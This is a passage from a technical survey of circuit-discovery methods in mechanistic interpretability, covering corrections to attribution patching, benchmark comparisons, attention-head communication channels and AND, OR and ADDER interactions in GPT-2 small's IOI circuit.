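*When Attribution Patching Lies* adds the second term as a correction. Computing all of $H$ would be impractical, but a second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ directly. Suppose $M = a^2$, with $a = 2$ on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The true change is −4. The slope at 2 is 4, so attribution patching predicts $4 \times (-2) = -8$. The correction adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times (-2)^2 = 4$, which gives the exact answer.

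Real models also have higher-order terms, so a single correction can overshoot. A multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ smaller steps and corrects each one, so the bound on the remaining error shrinks as $1/K^2$. Zhang and Wang tested both versions on attention heads in models from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 9B. They measured error as the mean absolute error of the scores for the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects.

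| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M | IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 small | Year ranges | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

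The correction works well for IOI in most models but removes little of the error on factual recall. Integrated gradients applied to one head at a time should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but with ten steps it also had an error of 40.6% on factual recall in Gemma 2 2B. Its error on IOI in Pythia 410M was still 18.5% with 35 steps, so something other than curvature may contribute to the measured error.

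Head 4.11 shows how an estimation error can change the circuit a search finds. Wang and colleagues identified it as a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, although Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head. Its true effect on the metric was 0.765, which ranked seventh. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a search that kept only the top 20 heads would miss it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

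Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia 410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Computing the score requires the second-order term, so anyone who has the score can apply the one-step correction without further computation. The score is more useful for deciding which estimates to check with multi-step corrections or real patches.

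In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use real patches to correct the estimates for components they didn't patch. On the same prompt, the estimates for many components are wrong in the same direction, so their method patches a small sample, takes the median error and adds it to the unchecked estimates. It uses the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. For MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B, with 256 real patches per layer, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. They caution that accurate scores for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because running a circuit means replacing many components at once.

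### Which methods lead on benchmarks

The 2023 comparisons scored methods by how well they agreed with hand-made circuits. On that measure, EAP did better than ACDC on two of the three tasks Syed and colleagues tested. On the docstring task, running EAP and then ACDC on the remaining edges did better than EAP alone. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and the reference circuits were imperfect. The IOI reference, for example, had 1,041 edges, some of which were probably unnecessary.

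The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead runs the discovered circuits at a range of sizes. One of its scores measures how far their performance deviates from the full model's, so lower is better. Zhang and Wang ran four gradient methods on the public test set:

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
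|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.035 | 0.032 | **0.025** | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 | **0.018** |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.060 | **0.027** |
| Gemma 2 2B, IOI | **0.045** | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Gemma 2 2B, multiple choice | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.092 | **0.051** |
| Gemma 2 2B, science questions | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.024 | **0.017** |

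The five-step correction beats both EAP and EAP-IG in five of the six settings, and in the same five on MIB's other main score, which rewards circuits for high performance even when they outperform the full model. EAP-IG, which Cheng and colleagues describe as state of the art, beats plain EAP everywhere on that second score but does worse on the first in all three Gemma settings in the table. The five-step correction is the strongest of these four methods, but the comparison includes neither ACDC nor learned masks.

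*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does include ACDC in its comparison, and the results strongly favour it. The paper gave EAP-IG the same number of edges that ACDC had kept. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the original accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99%. Part of the gap may come from comparing the methods at the size ACDC produced, whereas MIB averages over many sizes. ACDC also reruns the model after every cut, so it can detect when earlier cuts have made an edge more important. EAP-IG ranks all the edges once, before removing any. If the model is small enough, it still makes sense to combine gradients with patching, as Syed and colleagues recommended in 2023, using gradients to discard the least promising edges and real patches to decide among the rest.

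## What a head sends to each of its readers

An edge score measures how much a reader depends on a head, but not what the reader takes from the head's output. The edge from S-inhibition head 7.9 to name mover 9.9 could have the same score whether it carried the name "John", the place where "John" first occurred, or both. A head in GPT-2 small can write in up to 64 independent directions, and each reader responds to some of them more than others. To find out what an edge carries, researchers break the weights into single directions and check which of them the head's output uses.

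### Two readers of one vector

A singular value decomposition splits a head's query-key matrix, which determines where it attends, into 64 simple terms:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term pairs a query direction $u_k$ with a key direction $v_k$, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ gives the strength of the pair. When an earlier component writes a vector $o$ at the current position, it adds

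$$(o^\top u_k)\;\sigma_k\;(v_k^\top x_j)$$

to the reader's score for token $j$ through pair $k$, leaving out the constant scaling. This contribution is large only if $o$ points partly along $u_k$ and the stream at token $j$ points partly along $v_k$. For a component that affects the reader's keys, the investigator projects its output on $v_k$ instead.

Suppose a head writes $o = (2, 1)$ at the current position, where the stream holds nothing else. Two earlier tokens, "red" and "blue", have the stream vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Readers A and B each have a single pair of directions with $\sigma = 2$. For A, both directions are $(1, 0)$, and for B, both are $(0, 1)$.

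| Reader | Projection of $o$ | Score for "red" | Score for "blue" | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0 | 98% on "red" |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 88% on "blue" |

The two readers use different parts of the head's output. Deleting the first coordinate would leave A's attention split evenly and would not affect B. A corrupted prompt that changed the output to $(2, -1)$ would not affect A but would send 88% of B's attention to "red".

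### Token and position signals

As described earlier, Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences to separate a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, from a position signal, which identifies where that name first occurred. They tested six combinations in all and found that a simple sum fits the results:

$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

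Each $S$ is 1 if the patched output carries the original signal and −1 if it carries the opposite one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ can also be 0, when the name is unrelated to the prompt. The mean error is 7% of the original logit difference. The measured values exceed the formula's in all six cases, by about 0.28 on average, which suggests a slight preference for the right name that depends on neither signal.

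The position signal probably encodes a distance rather than a fixed place in the sentence. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the two occurrences of "John", and the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56).

They then looked for the source of this signal by patching the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with an altered position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The earlier heads therefore send the S-inhibition heads most of the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads probably read the name directly from the second "John", since they attend to it. The S-inhibition heads then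 send both the position and the name to the name movers.

### Low-rank communication channels

These experiments identify the signals by what differs between prompts but don't locate them in the residual stream. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues looked for the signals' directions in the weights. They decomposed the writer's OV matrix into 64 components, each writing along a single direction, and measured how much each component overlaps with the reader's matrix.

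For S-inhibition head 8.6 and name mover 9.9, one component's overlap was five standard deviations above the average. One component also dominated in the other S-inhibition heads. Duplicate-token head 3.0 reaches the values of the S-inhibition heads mainly through two components. Merullo and colleagues call such narrow connections communication channels, using a term from Elhage and colleagues.

To test whether the model uses these channels, they deleted one component at a time and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the correct name than to the first occurrence of the repeated name. This preference usually fell by 7% to 14%, but deleting the component in head 7.3 had little effect. A modest drop is unsurprising because the other three S-inhibition heads were intact each time.

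A second test shows that the channel carries a position signal. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with vectors of different lengths and signs along its main direction. Vectors at one end of this line made head 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and vectors at the other end made it avoid the second, whichever name was the right answer. The replacement vectors came from the weights and contained no information about the prompt.

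Makelov and colleagues warned that patching a direction can change a model's behaviour for misleading reasons, so Merullo and colleagues also patched the channels between minimally different prompts. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference and switched the model's answer in 35% of cases, compared with −8% and 0% for a baseline from Makelov's work.

The same heads help GPT-2 small find the missing item when a prompt lists several objects and then repeats all but one. Merullo and colleagues could steer head 9.9 to a chosen object in the list by setting three components from the S-inhibition heads. When they chose the settings according to the right answer's position, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% for three objects and reached about 51% for eight, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. Because they supplied the position, these figures measure what the channel can carry rather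 than how well the model could do unaided. At around nine or ten objects, the regions for different positions began to break up, which may help explain why the model fails on longer lists.

The method did not find a similarly narrow channel for key composition between previous-token and induction heads. It also relied on a circuit that other researchers had already mapped, and it can't compute query and key overlaps in models with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys according to their positions.

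### Which directions a prompt uses

Weights show which channels exist, but not which ones the model uses on a given prompt. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) decomposed attention scores on 256 IOI prompts into 64 terms each. For each score, they set aside the largest group of terms that added up to zero or less. This typically left 20 or fewer terms, and often only two or three.

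The number of directions varies with the head's function. Previous-token head 4.11 mostly uses one, and S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently uses about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, which makes sense because recognising a repeated token means comparing many of its properties.

Keeping only these directions also makes the writers easier to find. When Franco and Crovella used the full vectors, many earlier heads seemed to contribute to name mover 9.9, and the known S-inhibition heads did not stand out. When they used only the relevant directions, head 8.6 stood out clearly, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 were also prominent.

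They also removed signals in two ways, which helps to distinguish shared signals from separate ones at a branch point. A local removal subtracts the signal from one reader's input, while a global removal subtracts it from the writer's output, so every later component loses it. The global removal had the larger effect for some edges, presumably because several readers use the same signal, and the local removal had the larger effect for others, perhaps because later components had modified the signal before it reached the reader.

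### Attention-causal communication

In the next version of the method, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to a token if those components had not written to that subspace. They call this attention-causal communication (ACC).

To keep the calculation linear, ACC replaces the attention weight with the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. This can credit components that don't change the attention weight. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 4 and −10. The first token's attention weight is 50%, and its score is 7 above the average of the others. A component that lowers the third score to −20 raises this gap to 12, but the attention weight stays at 50%.

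ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced, works with the real attention weight. For a head that attends from one token to token $s$, it finds the signals in the query as follows:

1. Write the residual stream at the current token as a sum of the outputs of all earlier components.
2. Project each output on each query direction $u_k$. Every combination of a component and a direction is one candidate signal. Head 9.9 has 118 earlier components (counting the embedding as one) and 64 directions, which gives 7,552 candidates.
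3. Calculate how much each candidate $i$ adds to the score of every token $j$ that the head could attend to. These contributions $C_{ij}$ add up exactly to the scores.
4. Estimate each candidate's effect on the attention weight with integrated gradients:

$$\text{effect}_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j p_j(t)\,C_{ij}\Big)\,dt$$

5. Remove the candidate with the largest estimated effect, recalculate the attention weight, and continue until the weight falls below a threshold $\tau$. The removed candidates are the signals.

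In step 4, $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight on token $j$ when all the scores are multiplied by $t$. The formula accounts for competition between tokens. For example, a candidate that adds 5 to every score has an estimated effect of zero, which is correct because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

For IOI prompts, Franco and colleagues set $\tau = 2.5/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. At the final "to" of the 14-token example, the threshold is about 18%. To find signals in the keys, they use the directions $v_k$ and remove each candidate from all $n$ tokens at once.

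To build a whole circuit, the method starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit, finds the signals that drive their attention, and repeats the search on the heads that wrote those signals. This requires one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. Changing the coordinates of the residual stream vectors also lets the method handle RoPE with one decomposition per head.

The stopping rule affects which signals the search finds. If either of two signals could sustain the attention alone, the search has to remove both, so it finds backups that single ablations would miss. But if the attention depends on both signals together, removing one may be enough to stop the search, and the other won't appear in the trace.

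### What the traces contain

Franco and colleagues compared the average size of the two methods' traces on the IOI task. They also measured what share of the ACC++ signals had a recognisable meaning.

| Model | ACC edges | ACC++ edges | Signals judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The smaller traces agree with reference circuits about as well as the old ones, so many of the extra edges were probably unnecessary. Most of the remaining signals use a single direction. Removing these signals changed performance on the IOI task more than removing random signals did.

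The interpretability figures need more caution. A language model wrote a description of each signal from the 40 text excerpts that matched it best. A language model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of those excerpts and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the matching excerpts. Passing this test shows that the description captures something, but not that it is precise. The median accuracy was 70% in GPT-2 small and 60% in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 50% for guessing.

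Tracing each prompt separately also showed differences that an average would hide. The traces formed two groups in GPT-2 small, split by which name came first, while in Pythia-160M they grouped by the wording of the template. Name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2 small's groups, but the signals it receives at the final token have partly opposite directions in the two groups.

When the correct name comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at "to", and head 9.9 matches the two signals. When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

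The opposite directions fit Merullo and colleagues' finding that one end of a channel suppresses the first name and the other end suppresses the second. But a change of sign alone can't explain the two groups, because Franco and colleagues ignored sign when they compared the edges and directions in each trace. A circuit averaged over both name orders, like the original IOI circuit, may therefore combine two partly different circuits.

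Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages in the multilingual model mGPT. They translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. Circuits for different languages shared many components, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language. The traces grouped first by name order and then by language, and closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation with syntactic distance was 0.83, but there were only six pairs of languages.

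ACC++ explains why a head attends to a token, but not what the head then copies from it, because it decomposes only the query-key matrix. It also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, and its threshold is a rule of thumb.

### Heads with several functions

A head that can send several signals may also do several unrelated jobs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 across a broad range of text. Earlier research had identified one early head as part of a mechanism for measuring line width. This head attends from each line break to a previous one, but it also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

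The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which is good evidence that the behaviours are distinct. Luger and colleagues haven't split the head into three heads that together reproduce the original, which would be a stronger test. They also can't fully explain the behaviour with years. The head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits years up to 1999 the same way.

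Heads that are active in varied examples may still have a single function. Another head in the same model selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but it is also active in sentiment classification and dialogue. Its activations form one continuous cloud, and in the examples Luger and colleagues examined, it always copied content that the model had marked as relevant. They think this is probably a single function that needs many directions, but they have not described it precisely enough to test.

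One function can also be spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines heads that attend to the previous token and finds that they read from and write to largely separate subspaces. Together, they can move more information than one head could. Even head 1.1 of the model it studies puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so it may have other functions too.

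In these models, researchers have to infer each head's functions from its behaviour. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial sequences that combine several independent processes, so the correct computation for each process is known. The models represented the processes in perpendicular subspaces but did not always compute them in separate heads. Some heads served one process, some worked together on one, and others contributed to several. The task constrains only the sum of the heads' outputs, so the heads can divide the work in many ways. The experiment shows that heads can share independent computations, but it does not measure how often they do so in language models.

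In circuit tracing, an edge between two heads can therefore combine unrelated signals. Splitting the edge by direction helps separate them if they use different directions, as they do for the line-width head.

### Choosing connections token by token

Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention*, argue that sharing heads also limits what a transformer can compute. They describe what reader $j$ receives from earlier heads at one token as

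$$\sum_i c_{ij}\,\bar{C}_{ij}\,o_i$$

where $\bar{C}_{ij}$ is the fixed virtual weight between writer $i$ and reader $j$, and $c_{ij}$ can vary from token to token. In an ordinary transformer, a head can effectively switch itself off by attending to a token from which it copies almost nothing. This switches off the whole head, so $c_{ij}$ is always a product $g_i\,g'_j$ of one factor for the writer and one for the reader.

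Suppose a token requires writer 1 to reach only reader 1, and writer 2 only reader 2. Both writers and both readers have to be on, so writer 1 also reaches reader 2 and writer 2 also reaches reader 1, unless the virtual weights for those two connections are zero. If they are zero, the model can't use those connections on another token that requires them.

Extra heads can solve the problem, because the model can keep several versions of each reader with different fixed connections. Xiao and colleagues prove how many heads this takes. For two readers to choose freely among 100 writers, each reader needs nine heads. The last layer of GPT-2 small has 36 query, key and value inputs, which can read from 132 earlier heads. For all 36 to choose freely among those heads, each would need at least 132 heads of its own.

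This result is about weights and counts two heads as connected whenever their virtual weight isn't zero. In the example with "red" and "blue", a head that writes $(2, 0)$ on one token and $(0, 1)$ on another reaches only reader A with the first output and only reader B with the second. A head with fixed weights can therefore send signals to different readers by changing the direction of its output. This uses up directions that could carry other information, so the limit remains, but real models may need far fewer extra heads than the theorem implies. The proof also excludes routes through MLPs, which could direct signals to different readers in the same way, with some overhead.

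Loom attention lets the model choose the connections directly. Each token has a small memory with a fixed number of slots, usually twice the number of heads in a layer. An earlier head writes its output $o_i$ to the memory with a key $k_i$, and a later head reads it with a query $q_j$, so the reader receives $\sum_i (q_j^\top k_i)\,o_i$. The model computes new keys and queries at every token, and can produce any pattern of connections as long as no more writers are active than there are slots. With the attention residuals described earlier, the model also chooses what to read at each token, but among whole layers rather than single heads.

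Xiao and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in this way on 300 billion tokens. With no worked examples in the prompt, it averaged 59.9% on ten benchmarks, the same as Pythia-12B, while the ordinary Pythia model of the same size averaged 56.3%. It needed about 2% more computation and ran at 86% to 92% of the ordinary model's speed. In the second half of its layers, 74% of the heads were active on average, compared with 23% in Pythia.

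Some of the improvement was possible without choosing connections token by token. Xiao and colleagues also trained versions of a smaller model with 432 million parameters, and one that learned a single fixed set of keys and queries for all tokens still achieved 56% of the full design's gain.

Tracing information flow in such a model would also require calculating $q_j^\top k_i$ at each token. Merullo and colleagues compared weight matrices, but here the virtual weights through the memory are the same for every pair of heads, so that comparison would not show which heads communicate through it.

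## How paths combine where they meet

Two edges into the same head can have equal scores and still play different roles. The head may need both inputs, either one may be enough, or each may contribute separately. An investigator has to know which of these holds, because patching one input can show no effect when another input is enough by itself.

### AND, OR and ADDER

Heimersheim and Nanda described AND and OR relations between the inputs to a component. Chen and colleagues added a third relation, ADDER, and developed a search method based on all three.

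- **AND:** the reader responds only if both inputs are present.
- **OR:** the reader responds fully if either input is present.
- **ADDER:** each input contributes its own amount, whatever the other does.

Chen and colleagues built a tiny one-layer transformer for each relation. Two heads, $A_1$ and $A_2$, each write 1 to a one-dimensional stream, except in the ADDER version, where $A_2$ writes 1.5. A corrupted head writes 0. An MLP reads the sum of the two heads' outputs, $x$. ReLU, a function many MLPs use, replaces negative numbers with zero.

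| Relation | MLP output | Both clean | Only $A_1$ clean | Only $A_2$ clean | Neither clean | Noising $A_1$ | Denoising $A_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | $\text{ReLU}(x)$ | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Noising misses OR inputs because it corrupts one input while the other stays clean, and the clean one is enough to produce the output. Denoising starts with both inputs corrupted, so it misses AND inputs, where restoring one has no effect without the other.

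The same result follows from a short calculation. Let $f(a,b)$ be the output, with 1 for a clean input and 0 for a corrupted one. The sizes of the two effects for the first input are

$$N_1 = f(1,1) - f(0,1), \qquad D_1 = f(1,0) - f(0,0)$$

and the gap between them is

$$N_1 - D_1 = f(1,1) - f(0,1) - f(1,0) + f(0,0)$$

Swapping the two inputs leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so both inputs have the same gap. The gap is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER. In the earlier diamond, noising the two branches gave effects of 4 and 3, and denoising them gave 2 and 1, so the gap is 2 on both branches. The diamond's output is partly the sum of separate contributions from its inputs and partly an effect that requires both inputs together.

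*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the same relation for a single component and everything that bypasses it. The component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus an interaction with the rest of the model.

Heimersheim and Nanda give an example of AND in which the model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads both words there raises the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted input, noising detects the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Denoising detects only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already contains the combined result. Path patching can restore the answer by making two paths clean at the same time, one from "Nobel" to the head and one from "Peace" to the neuron.

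### How a transformer produces each relation

The residual stream only adds vectors, so any other way of combining them has to occur in a component that reads them. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains that the softmax and the MLP's activation function belong inside the graph's nodes, and that circuit searches also treat normalisation as part of the component that reads the vectors.

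A softmax can produce all three relations from the same two writers. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and each writer adds 6 to the score of the correct one. The relation depends on how far the correct token's initial score is below the other's.

| Starting score gap | Attention with neither writer | With one writer | With both writers | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 0.01% | 4.7% | 95.3% | close to AND |
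| −6 | 0.2% | 50% | 99.8% | ADDER |
| −3 | 4.7% | 95.3% | 99.99% | close to OR |

Other tokens in the prompt can change the starting gap, so two heads may be interchangeable on one sentence but both be needed on another. A product inside a head, such as an attention weight times a value, also resembles an AND when each factor comes from a different earlier component.

An MLP neuron can act as an AND gate if it needs two inputs to pass its threshold, and as an OR gate if one input is enough to saturate the result. Between these extremes, it may respond almost linearly and act as an ADDER gate.

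Layer normalisation can resemble OR because it rescales the whole vector. Suppose the stream holds a vector of length 1, and two writers each add 3 in the same perpendicular direction. After rescaling to length 1, the component in that direction is 0 with neither writer, 0.95 with one and 0.99 with both. Normalisation can also resemble AND, for example if one writer adds a weak signal and the other cancels a large vector that would otherwise leave the signal very small after rescaling.

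Vaidyanathan and colleagues express all these cases in terms of curvature:

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, $\delta_B$ is the same difference for everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar{H}$ contains the metric's second derivatives, averaged over the region between the clean and corrupted states. The interaction is small if the two prompts are similar, even in a highly nonlinear model.

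The choice of corrupted prompt can hide an AND or OR relation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task by noising and by denoising. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 when the corrupted prompts only swapped the names, but 0.51 when they used three unrelated names.

### Which search methods miss which inputs

The toy readers also show how each kind of automated search behaves. For the OR reader, ACDC permanently cuts $A_1$ because doing so doesn't change the output. It then has to keep $A_2$, because nothing else supplies the signal. If it tested $A_2$ first, it would keep $A_1$ instead. Edge Pruning also keeps only one of the two, since a second edge would make the circuit larger without improving its output. The starting values of the masks determine which one it keeps.

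Edge attribution patching (EAP) misses both inputs to the OR reader because it uses the MLP's slope on the clean input, where $x = 2$ and the OR reader is flat. The AND reader has a slope of 1 there, so EAP scores both of its inputs correctly. On the corrupted input, where $x = 0$, the OR reader has a slope of 1 and the AND reader is flat.

Chen and colleagues derived the following pattern and confirmed it on the toy models.

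| Search method | Patch | AND inputs found | OR inputs found | ADDER inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search (ACDC) | noising | all | one | all |
| Gradient estimate (EAP) | noising | all | none | all |
| Learned masks (Edge Pruning) | noising | all | one | all |
| Greedy search (ACDC) | denoising | one | all | all |
| Gradient estimate (EAP) | denoising | none | all | all |
| Learned masks (Edge Pruning) | denoising | one | all | all |

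As the diamond showed for ACDC, this pattern holds only if the effects are large enough to pass the search's threshold.

Averaging gradients at points between the corrupted and clean inputs, as EAP-IG does, would avoid the blind spots in this example. Each input to the AND reader and the OR reader would score 0.5, so the search would find all four edges, but the scores would not distinguish AND from OR.

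Many benchmarks would not reveal these differences. They use small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, so that the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs and found no measurable interaction at any component in 99 of them. A search method can do well on those 99 without having to detect any AND or OR relations.

### Combining noising and denoising

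Since each kind of patch finds what the other misses, Chen and colleagues use both:

1. Search by noising, starting from the clean input, and keep the edges whose corrupted values change the output.
2. Search by denoising, starting from the corrupted input, and keep the edges whose clean values change the output.
3. Adjust the two searches until the circuits have about the same number of edges.
4. Label an edge AND if only the noising circuit contains it, OR if only the denoising circuit does, and ADDER if both do.

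The method can also produce one combined circuit. The ACDC version adds the changes in KL divergence from the two patches and compares the sum with the threshold. The EAP version adds the two gradient scores. For Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues train two sets of masks separately and average them, because the two objectives can interfere when trained together. Each version takes roughly twice as much computation as the original search.

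The labels were tested by removing one or two randomly chosen edges into the same reader in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit and measuring the change in KL divergence, 30 times for each reader. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one, as expected if losing either input already disables the reader. Removing two ADDER edges had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect.

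The OR result is the weakest of the three, because the noising search had already excluded those edges for having little effect. An edge that the intact model never uses would give the same result. A stronger test would remove every input in an OR group and check whether the reader fails.

### The relations in the IOI circuit

Chen and colleagues looked up the function of each head in the hand-made IOI map and compared the inputs to each reader. AND inputs mostly come from heads with different functions. For example, some induction heads need both previous-token and duplicate-token heads, and some name movers need both S-inhibition and induction heads. OR inputs come almost entirely from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

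This is expected if heads with the same function can replace each other. But some of the AND edges, including those from duplicate-token heads to induction heads, do not appear in the hand-made map. They may be errors in the automated search or real connections that the map omits, and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

ADDER inputs often involve MLPs and combine early layers with late ones, while OR inputs usually come from layers close to the component that reads them. The three name movers add their contributions at the output. Across tasks, ADDER groups had the largest effects on the output.

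The relative number of edges of each type is less informative. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, whereas Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER edges, so the proportions depend heavily on the search method. Some of the balance is also due to arithmetic. If two circuits have the same number of edges, the number found only in the first equals the number found only in the second, so the procedure will report as many AND edges as OR edges, whatever the model contains.

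The labels could be used to predict whether two tasks can share a model without conflict. Two tasks conflict when one uses an edge that must be removed for the other, unless that edge is one of several OR inputs for the first task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, apply this idea while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They translate the circuits for two tasks into logical clauses and count how many conflict.

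### Where the labels fail

The procedure can mislabel ADDER edges when the noising and denoising circuits differ greatly in size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the procedure labels them AND. If the denoising circuit is much larger, the procedure labels ADDER edges OR instead. In the original experiments on the IOI task, a noising circuit of 100 edges gave acceptable error scores when the denoising circuit also had about 100 edges. Equal size is a practical rule and does not guarantee correct labels.

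Real effects vary by degree and rarely fall into three clean groups. With a cutoff of 1.5 for both patches, the diamond's edge from A to B would count as ADDER because its effects are 4 and 2, while the edge from A to C would count as AND because its effects are 3 and 1. The labels differ even though both branches meet at the same point and share the same interaction.

Name mover head 9.9 does not fit neatly into a category. In experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, denoising it raised the logit difference by 2.575, while noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The rest of the model can largely, but not completely, replace the head. This detail is lost if the head is given only a category label, so it is better to report both numbers.

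**Effects that change sign.** Some interactions fit none of the three relations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads therefore help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

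Interactions with the same sign can also have different causes. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated an S-inhibition head together with a negative name mover, the logit difference fell by more than the sum of their separate effects. Ablating two interchangeable heads would give the same result, but these heads do not replace each other. Negative name movers lower the logit difference, and much of that reduction depends on the S-inhibition heads. Without head 8.6, for example, the reduction from head 10.7 shrinks from 1.25 to 0.62.

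**Relations inside other relations.** Chen and colleagues assume that the reader connects directly to the output. If another AND relation lies in between, both patches can miss the same inputs. Suppose the output is

$$(A_1 \text{ OR } A_2) \text{ AND } B$$

Noising $A_1$ has no effect because $A_2$ is still clean. Denoising $A_1$ has no effect either, because $B$ is still corrupted. The same is true of $A_2$, so single-edge scores from both noising and denoising miss the whole OR group. A greedy search may still find the group, depending on the order in which it tests the edges.

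If two of the early heads in the IOI circuit (the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads) are interchangeable, denoising is unlikely to reveal it. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched one head at a time, all nine of these heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 did under denoising, at rank 19.

One input from each OR group is enough to reproduce the model's output, so adding the others doesn't usually make a circuit more faithful. With ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as circuits from noising alone. EAP's circuits did become more faithful, because EAP had been missing OR inputs entirely. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical because faithfulness doesn't usually improve.

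**Larger groups.** If $k$ inputs are interchangeable, noising any $k-1$ of them has no effect, so testing pairs isn't always enough. The 118 components before head 9.9 form 6,903 pairs and 266,916 groups of three, and each group would need its own patched run.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, learn which groups are worth testing instead of testing them all. Their method patches sampled sets of heads, moving from large sets to smaller ones, and gradually favours the heads whose sets have the largest effects. For Llama 3.1 8B, this took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately.

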